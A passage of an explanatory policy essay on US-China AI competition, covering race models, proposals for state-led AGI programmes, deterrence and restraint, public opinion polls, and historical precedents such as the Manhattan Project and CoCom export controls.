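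Safety research can also fail to make states safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that safer technology can lead states to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. For example, a state might use a cautious version of a weapon, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, because the more powerful version carries a 40 per cent chance. If researchers cut that 40 per cent to 20, the state may switch to the powerful version and double its risk of disaster.

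Stafford and colleagues also find that a hostile rival that is capable but slightly behind may gamble to catch up, so the shared risk falls once it draws level. In the two-team model above, by contrast, a narrower lead always increases the risk. If Stafford and colleagues are right, an export control that keeps a hostile rival just behind could produce the most dangerous kind of race.

In these models a race is hard to avoid once enmity is high. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms can speed up, pause and respond to each other at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms pace themselves without an agreement or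 regulator. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reached the apparently opposite result, that ignorance is safer, because its teams choose only once, so information can only give them a reason to cut safety. The firms in the later model choose repeatedly and can use information to reward or punish each other. Repeated choice seems closer to how companies and governments behave over several years, which counts against secret national programmes.

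Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of competition in a scenario where AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this progression in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power they may use for research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. A single company that slows down achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 per cent, for example, is an input based on another group's judgement.

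These researchers all assume some conflict between safety and speed. In the 2013 model, a team that adds 0.1 to its safety always loses 0.1 from its score. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reduce the danger only by waiting. Some safety work does take time, such as testing a model for months before release. But a company that stops its coding assistant from deleting customers' files makes the product both safer and easier to sell. The larger the share of safety work that also improves the product, the less worrying a race should be.

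### The case for a state-led race

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that it would bring a decisive military advantage, that AI companies could not keep Chinese spies out, and that the US government would end up leading its development. His best argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. The two-team model partly supports this argument, since at an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

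In November of that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power.

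The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposed AI initiative was named after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but it relied on private companies. A forum thread, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), quotes a passage calling for broad multiyear contracts. The state would set the goal and pay companies to build the models, so a government could fund a race without taking over AI development.

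One reply is that China may not be racing to build AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings testimony to Congress, says Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors rather than to achieve AGI. If that is correct, an American crash programme could start the race Washington wants to win. But China's leaders could change their goal, perhaps without announcing it, and the Chinese armed forces have long wanted AI for their own purposes.

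The size of the lead is a further difficulty. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's own view that the two countries were "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. A state programme would then have to create the lead that is supposed to make it safe. The formula gives a 100 per cent chance of disaster when there is no lead. Nobody should take that figure literally, but it does mean that such a programme would be most dangerous in its early stage.

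Even a country with a comfortable lead would have to use some of it for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that racing leaves less time for this research at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from it. The leaders of a programme that Congress had funded to win the race would find it hard to justify a pause. Gibbons (2026), who criticises the comparison with the atomic bomb in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

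### Deterrence and restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would act against such a programme. A state that feared another's superintelligence could sabotage the project, for instance by a cyberattack on its data centres. Each side knows this, so each has a reason not to race for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It denies advocating attacks and says it describes a form of deterrence that may soon exist and that governments could make stable.

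Deterrence through sabotage is attractive because it does not require trust, but each side must be able to see what the other is building, and both must agree on which projects justify sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. They also think deterrence would become unstable once states protected their projects against attack. A government that saw its rival moving data centres underground might decide to strike before the work was finished.

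*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But if so, a state would have strong reason to go to war to stop a rival from gaining that advantage. The paper also cites the risk of losing control of the AI and the damage that a race could do to liberal democracy at home.

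They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Spencer and Brander's subsidy example can show the difference if subsidising represents racing and one number is changed. A country that races alone now gets 20 instead of 35, because victory brings a risk of war or of losing control. Each country should then hold back if the other holds back (25 rather than 20) and race if the other races (10 rather than 5). If it is unsure what the other will do, it should hold back when it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back.

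Supporters of racing can accept this reasoning and still favour racing. A government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 20 per cent does better by racing, even though both countries would prefer to stop. It may also reject the assumed payoffs. If the danger is small, the payoff from racing alone returns to 35 and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, much as low danger leads to racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Katzke and Futerman consider cooperation achievable, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments are stronger if governments can check what others are doing.

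### Critics of race rhetoric

Some scholars object to describing AI development as a race. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it spreads distrust and makes cooperation harder. In the terms of the 2013 model, race talk raises enmity. The obvious reply is that changing the language will not slow down a rival that really is racing.

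Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts the competition for the sake of argument and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. He thinks dropping them would make sense only if a lead lasted, if regulation slowed innovation significantly, and if getting ahead without safeguards made the country safer. As evidence that a lead may not last, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules often help companies innovate, though he notes that much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. He also expects deregulation to make countries less safe by putting dangerous capabilities into more hands, including those of people who might build biological weapons.

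The shrinking gap is good evidence that speed does not produce a lasting lead. But Abiri's opponents can also use it to argue that a pause of a few months would erase the United States' whole advantage. How fast rivals copy also depends partly on policy. Companies publish research and sell access to their models, and a secret state programme would do less of both. Abiri's figures describe how quickly capabilities spread under the current system, which Aschenbrenner wanted to replace.

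The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that companies benefit from talk of a race because it brings them government patronage. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, though claims that benefit them can still be true. Support for safeguards also extends beyond critics of business. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Washington, unlike Beijing, cannot order people to use AI, so companies that want Americans to adopt it need rules that make people trust it.

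Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask who is entitled to decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide whether to accept them. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use the supposed race with China to justify setting such limits themselves, and that poorly tested AI will weaken the armed forces that rely on it. A defence planner might answer that people will also die if waiting for better tests lets an enemy deploy a working system first.

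Critics of racing disagree with each other about the danger from AI almost as much as they disagree with supporters of racing. Khlaaf and Myers West regard the risk of human extinction from AI as speculative, while Katzke and Futerman base much of their case on the danger of losing control.

### Companies or public ownership

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, wants companies to stay in charge of AI development. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that nobody knows in advance which firms and ideas will succeed, and that competition is the best way to find out. If officials owned or directed AI companies, he argues, they would choose which firms succeed, and firms would work to please them. The economist Alfred Kahn found this problem so deep-rooted at the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline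 regulator, that he helped to abolish the board in the Carter years. Thierer also fears for free speech, since a government with a stake in an AI company could influence what its models say. He would rather the government use taxes or general regulations.

Race models expose a weakness in this position. In Gan's scenario, competition for the prize causes most of the extra danger, and a company that cares about safety cannot fix this alone. Ding and Dafoe's work on strategic assets suggests a similar problem with theft, since a company will spend on security only up to what it would itself lose. But neither problem requires state ownership to solve. A common limit on research speed could be a general regulation, the kind of tool Thierer prefers, although he might well object to a rule this strict.

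China's progress does not clearly favour either side of the dispute. Thierer (2025) told a congressional hearing on DeepSeek that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. But DeepSeek is a private Chinese company, so its success is weak evidence that state direction works better.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership for reasons that have little to do with beating China. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argues that if AI is as vital to the nation as AI companies' executives claim, it is too important to leave in the hands of a few billionaires. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he adds that the owners should get no compensation and calls the matter a "sovereignty question". This is also securitisation, but it turns the companies' own security language against them and presents American companies as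 a threat to American democracy.

Ackerman's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national security. He admits that it may not allow outright nationalisation. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and a year later Congress let the government's power to requisition property under the act lapse. The political objection is at least as serious. Ackerman wants to protect people from concentrated power, but his plan would give the technology to the president and the Pentagon, and a later government could use it for surveillance or propaganda.

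*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a milder version. If the two companies failed financially, the government would turn their research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their data centres like public utilities. The laboratories would cooperate instead of duplicating each other's training runs. In the race models, this would leave fewer competing teams. But neither company has failed, and foreign competitors would remain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

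### Which disagreements evidence could settle

People on different sides often agree that the lead is small. The Commission called the two countries neck and neck, Abiri cites a gap of 2 per cent, and Schneier and Sanders put the best open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind. They disagree about whether a state programme could widen the lead and keep it. Researchers can measure how long competitors take to match a published model, but they know much less about unreleased models. They also cannot observe how fast secrets would leak from a state programme, because none exists yet.

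The level of danger matters most, because it determines whether racing or restraint is in a country's interest. It is also the hardest to measure. Gan runs his model with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and again with 25 per cent, and no experiment could establish which is closer to the truth. China's intentions are also a factual question, one that budgets, procurement records and the size of its largest training runs could help to answer.

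Enmity depends on both facts and values. Evidence about China's conduct can help an American official predict what China would do with superior AI, but deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept to prevent that is a value judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West's question about who should accept risks on the public's behalf is also one of values. Thierer mainly fears the power of government and Ackerman the power of wealth, so they could still disagree even if they agreed on every measurement.

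These choices would affect trade differently. A state-led race would need subsidies and contracts, which trade rules allow more readily than export bans, but it would probably also need bans to keep its results from China. An agreement to hold back might also restrict trade, since governments would struggle to verify it without tracking advanced chips. A government that owned an AI company would have a financial reason to keep foreign competitors out of its market. Trade could also be restricted if companies were left in charge, because a firm that fears Chinese competition can ask for protection on national security grounds.

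## What studies of official texts and public opinion show

A company that asks for protection on national security grounds is more likely to get it if officials and voters already think of AI as a security issue. Dafoe's first claim is that they come to think of it this way, and researchers have tested this claim using official documents and opinion polls.

### Threats and risks in American texts

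Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They searched government departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They then tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

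The study distinguishes threat-based from risk-based securitisation. Threat-based securitisation names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based securitisation addresses harms that could come from many sources and calls for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. An official worried about Chinese weapons might ban chip sales to China, while one worried about accidents might make every developer test its models. The codes follow this pattern. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once, whereas "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

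The clearest example compares a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission's report mentions China 696 times. "Militarization" accounts for 10.67 per cent of all codings in the report and 1.60 per cent in the order. For "regulation", the figures are 3.34 per cent and 20.32 per cent.

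Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the two bodies' mandates. They also consider the president's politics, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, but call the evidence inconclusive. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the documents differ in author, president and year. The documents also differ in purpose. An executive order instructs agencies, so it will naturally cover regulation more than a commission's report does.

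The coding has limits too. "Militarization" reaches 43.7 per cent in a report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, but that report was about AI and national security. Counting codes also does not distinguish describing military uses from calling for them. The article reports no check on whether a second person would have assigned the same codes. Because the researchers looked for documents that already discussed security or risk, they cannot say how common such language is in everything the government writes about AI.

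### Danger to a nation and danger to humanity

Most experts in the study described AI as a danger to humanity. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, for example, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays and Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda, instead presented China as the threat. But three of the expert texts came from one series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which exists to promote cooperation between countries. The finding may not hold for experts who work for defence companies or do not sign public statements.

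Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national and global framings reinforce each other when a country protects itself against a danger that others share. If the United States makes developers limit what their models reveal about biological weapons, people everywhere are safer. Even a measure aimed at China can have this effect, since a company that protects its model weights from Chinese spies also protects them from terrorists. The researchers point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for their own security before they negotiated a treaty against them.

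The framings conflict when each state sees the other as the danger, because both then have reason to race. The researchers argue that the outcome depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it defines the threat and responds to it. How a government defines the threat also matters for trade. It can apply a rule on biological risks to every supplier alike, as most-favoured-nation treatment requires, but a measure against an adversary has to discriminate.

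### Shared words in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a program to find terms that appeared within the same 15-word span more often than chance would predict.

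In the European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health", which suits a system that certifies AI much as it certifies medical devices. In the American texts it was tied to "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering qualities. The Chinese word *anquan* was tied to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words while their institutions govern different things, so an agreement on "AI safety" may hide the fact that the parties are not talking about the same thing.

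The American finding rests on very little text. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US documents. "Robustness" and "reliability" seem to occur just once each, since a single mention falls into 15 successive windows and the paper's tables show 15 windows for each word. "Finance", which the paper places at the core of American AI governance, occurs six times. The European finding has more support, since "health" occurs 83 times. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the overlap that Guo and Zhang attribute to the Chinese state may come from the language.

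They also argue that governments with such different ideas of AI cannot really be competing over a single asset, but two governments can define safety differently and still want the same chips. Their argument applies better to ordinary regulation. A company with a European safety certificate would still have to meet Chinese rules on registration and content, and the extra cost would discourage trade even if nobody mentioned national security.

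### Securitisation in China

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that Beijing uses security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its AI plans. He attributes this securitisation to old anxieties about China's technology, the need to protect the regime and tension with other great powers. He also warns that securitisation could turn China inward and damage the AI industry it is meant to build.

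A later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), finds that the American chatbot's success made Chinese officials fear both losing the technological competition and losing ideological control. This is some evidence that American progress raises enmity, in the sense used in race models. But one of Beijing's responses was to regulate generative AI at home to preserve stability, whereas the models predict that a state that is behind will drop precautions.

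Forsyth, in *Book Review*, reports that Zeng's book on the subject finds economic priorities more important than security in Chinese AI policy. This is compatible with securitisation if officials use security arguments to win support for economic goals. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, date the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese technology policy from 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. If they are right, Chinese policy already treated technology as a security matter before it turned to AI, so China is a poor example of AI causing securitisation.

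### An experiment on arms-race messages

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey in 2019 of 2,000 Americans, reached through the polling firm YouGov. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a part of the survey that tested whether different messages about an arms race with China changed people's views.

All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

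- A senior security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking urged people to use AI for the good of all, in an article that also warned of war.

Participants then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

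On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Even among its readers, the correlation was just −0.12, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. Few people therefore saw investment and cooperation as alternatives.

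The comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could only measure the effect of a further message. The nationalist article changed opinion little, but that does not show that race talk has no effect. The Hawking article carried the same warning of war as the Musk article and hardly changed opinion, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that appeals to humanity will produce restraint. The experiment predates ChatGPT and the chip controls, and people may respond differently now.

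### Recent polls on leadership and safety

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, in which 72 per cent rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public shared the government's view of AI as a competition the country must win.

A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) seemed to show less enthusiasm. Of 3,488 adults surveyed, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. The combined 77 per cent is close to RAND's figure, so the two surveys may have found much the same opinion but used different thresholds for reporting it.

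Neither question included the possible downsides of leadership. Three other polls did: a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Change Research survey in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and a Politico poll in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

| Poll | Possible cost named in the question | Result |
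|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), US adults | AI capabilities develop more slowly | 80% would keep rules on safety and data security; 9% would develop AI as quickly as possible |
| Change Research (Swartz), 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | The lead in AI passes to China | A majority prefer stricter rules |
| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | The United States falls behind | Respondents are split on whether slowing down is acceptable |

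Support for caution seems to weaken as its downside becomes more serious. The Politico result is striking because 63 per cent of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But Gallup asked about keeping rules, Change Research about stricter ones and Politico about slowing down. Nobody has put all three choices to the same people, so these differences could explain the pattern.

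When people rate several goals separately, competition with China ranks fairly low. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same about competing with China.

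### Cooperation, and how wording changes the answer

The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose repeatedly between two imaginary regulations whose features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices. A regulation could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

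Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. In the two countries that matter most for a race, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lawfare cautions against taking Chinese public acceptance of AI at face value, since people there do not form their views in an open information environment. The experiment also did not tell respondents that a rival might gain from a safer approach.

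American views on cooperation depend on who the partners are. In the Gallup survey, 42 per cent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in which the question about regulation mentioned only "other countries". In that poll, 51 per cent favoured coordination and 49 per cent preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

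Polls can produce opposite results even on a question of fact. Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and 12 per cent think the United States is. In a poll by the consultancy Public First, 51 per cent of US respondents put their own country ahead and 24 per cent chose China, according to Futurism. The remaining 25 per cent did not know, so nobody rated the two countries equal. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that Pew offered that answer, and 18 per cent chose it. This difference alone cannot explain the gap, so differences in the samples or in the rest of the wording probably matter too.

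Some survey questions are too vague to interpret. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 adults what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and 43 per cent expected a negative impact. They may have meant that the United States would lose, or that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

These polls include little about trade. The closest evidence is an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, in which a majority supported slowing China's AI development. This suggests that voters might support chip controls, but it doesn't show that they would accept lost sales or higher prices. American Compass found that even the group it calls "China Hawks" favoured closer economic cooperation over further separation, by 55 to 24 per cent. People may therefore support restrictions on one technology without wanting to give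 up open trade.

### From words to policy

Official texts on AI can be a poor guide to policy, even to whether a government is tightening or loosening export controls. Biden's executive order of October 2023 was mostly about managing risks, yet his administration expanded the controls on AI chips in the same month. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan to win a race for "global dominance" in AI, but that month it lifted its ban on exporting the chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed for China.

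Politicians can also use the language of an AI race to argue for less state control. In 2026 Trump cancelled an order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a weaker version followed two weeks later, with voluntary government testing of new models 30 days before release instead of 90. Abiri also finds that American politicians use the fear of falling behind as an argument against regulation. This kind of securitisation supports Dafoe's first claim but works against his second, that states take over the lead from companies.

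National strategies have a similar weakness as evidence. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, warns that governments often promise more in such documents than they can deliver. It is also hard to tell from a text whether the writer is sincere. Critics of AI race rhetoric suspect that some people who use it believe it while others deliberately exaggerate the Chinese threat, and both groups would use the same words.

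To show that a change of framing led to a policy, a researcher would have to establish which came first. A government that wants to use the GATT's security exception has to cite security, whatever its motive. Threat language in the text of a new export control may therefore result from the decision to impose the control.

A better design would follow several technologies over many years, including some that governments never restricted. The researcher would collect every relevant speech, hearing and report, including warnings that led to no controls, and record when threat language increased and when controls began. If framing matters, then among technologies with similar military uses and similar Chinese progress, controls should come sooner for those where threat language increased.

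A collection this large needs clear coding rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives an example from research on UN climate speeches. A speech counts as security framing if it links climate change to conflict, instability or the work of the Security Council, but a warning about rising seas alone is a borderline case. With similar rules for texts about AI, a language model could code thousands of documents while people checked a random sample.

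Even if the speeches clearly came before the controls, an outside event, such as a Chinese breakthrough, could have caused both. Internal memos and interviews could help show whether the argument itself changed officials' minds. A survey experiment could test the public's role separately. Half the participants would read that a chip ban protects national security, the other half would read that it protects American firms, and everyone would be told what the ban costs.

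## What earlier strategic technologies show

Governments called other technologies strategic long before AI, so historians can trace what happened over decades instead of guessing from speeches what governments will do. Dafoe's hypothesis raises the same questions about each case: who first described the technology as strategic, who led and paid for its development, what happened to trade, and whether openness returned.

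| Technology | Who first called it strategic | Who led and paid | What happened to trade | Did openness return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists | The state | Governments kept tight control of materials and designs | For civilian uses, under inspection |
| Spaceflight | Press and Congress, after Sputnik | The state | Little trade existed at first; the US later restricted satellite exports | Partly |
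| Goods sought by the Soviet bloc | The US government | Western companies and armed forces | Western governments banned listed exports | Yes, after the Cold War |
| Memory chips | American chip makers | Companies, with some state money | Price floors, a market-share target, retaliatory tariffs | Yes, within about ten years |
| Encryption | Intelligence agencies | The state, then companies and academics | The US restricted exports of strong products | Mostly, in 2000 |

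### The atomic bomb and the Moon landings

In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be interested in it. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it by the end of 1945. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4 per cent of US output. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants, but the government owned them and decided what they made. By late 1944 American intelligence officers had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued, which suggests that a programme started as a race can continue after the race is over.

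The Manhattan Project did little damage to world trade, because hardly anyone had traded in uranium or reactors before the war. The GATT's negotiators listed fissionable materials in its security exception. Civilian nuclear technology later became an export. President Eisenhower offered to share it in 1953, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote it and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

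In securitisation theory a leader persuades an audience that a threat exists, but in the space race the audience was alarmed first and the leader gave way. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and his chief of staff dismissed the idea of an "outer-space basketball game". Secret spy flights over the Soviet Union had given Eisenhower some idea of its real strength, a reason for calm that he could not give in public. Newspapers and Democrats in Congress were not reassured. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a new military research agency, and had begun to pay for science education.

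The Apollo Moon programme also took about 0.4 per cent of US output at its peak in 1966. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $120 billion a year, and the largest American technology companies already spend more than that on data centres. The US government had to pay for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings because no company could expect to profit from them. Companies expect to profit from AI, so a government can have a national AI industry without paying for most of it.

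*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several differences between the two technologies recur in these works. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Software is hard to monitor, unlike uranium, which inspectors can measure. AI also has uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons have a narrow military purpose. Finally, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, but the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

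Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because nuclear policies that would fail for AI are also instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries later agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but only once each could destroy the other. If the same holds for AI, China is unlikely to accept rules that lock in an American lead.

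The review also covers proposals to control AI chips the way governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, which makes them easier to control. But they are not radioactive, so they would be harder for inspectors to detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model can use it without repeating the training. Nuclear secrets did not stay secret for long, because Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study is among the 43, expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. Supporters of a new Manhattan Project therefore cannot assume that it would keep its lead.

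### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. It had no treaty because some governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against those countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from CoCom's history: controls spread, the target still obtained key technology, and the allies quarrelled.

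The allies meant to ban only goods with military value. But in the 1970s American officials shifted their attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, which is much harder to sort into civilian and military. A 1976 report argued for controlling ordinary computers on the grounds that they increased Soviet "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. Political pressure also favoured broader controls. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, members of Congress publicised this to voters, and no official wanted to be responsible for the next embarrassing sale. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controls for personal computers that were sold in shops all over the world.

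By the early 1980s about a thousand agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were working to steal foreign technology. Some Western firms also sold technology to the Soviet Union. A Toshiba company in Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state firm, supplied milling machines that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later.

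Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union stayed behind in technology mainly because of its own economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet and gained little from new methods. At one chemical plant, they made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

This makes it hard to tell how well CoCom worked. The West kept its lead, but the Soviet economy might have lagged anyway. The controls could still have slowed the Soviets despite the thefts, since a thief gets no training or spare parts and may wait years for a machine that a customer could order. The Pentagon's estimate also came from a department that wanted tighter controls. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress.

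The worst quarrel among the allies followed the declaration of martial law in Poland in 1981. The United States extended its sanctions to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of the members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect more friction over today's controls. They also judge Chinese companies to be far better than Soviet ones were at using foreign technology.

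American firms can lose customers in friendly countries too. When the United States tightened its rules on satellites, foreign manufacturers avoided the rules by designing satellites without American parts, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

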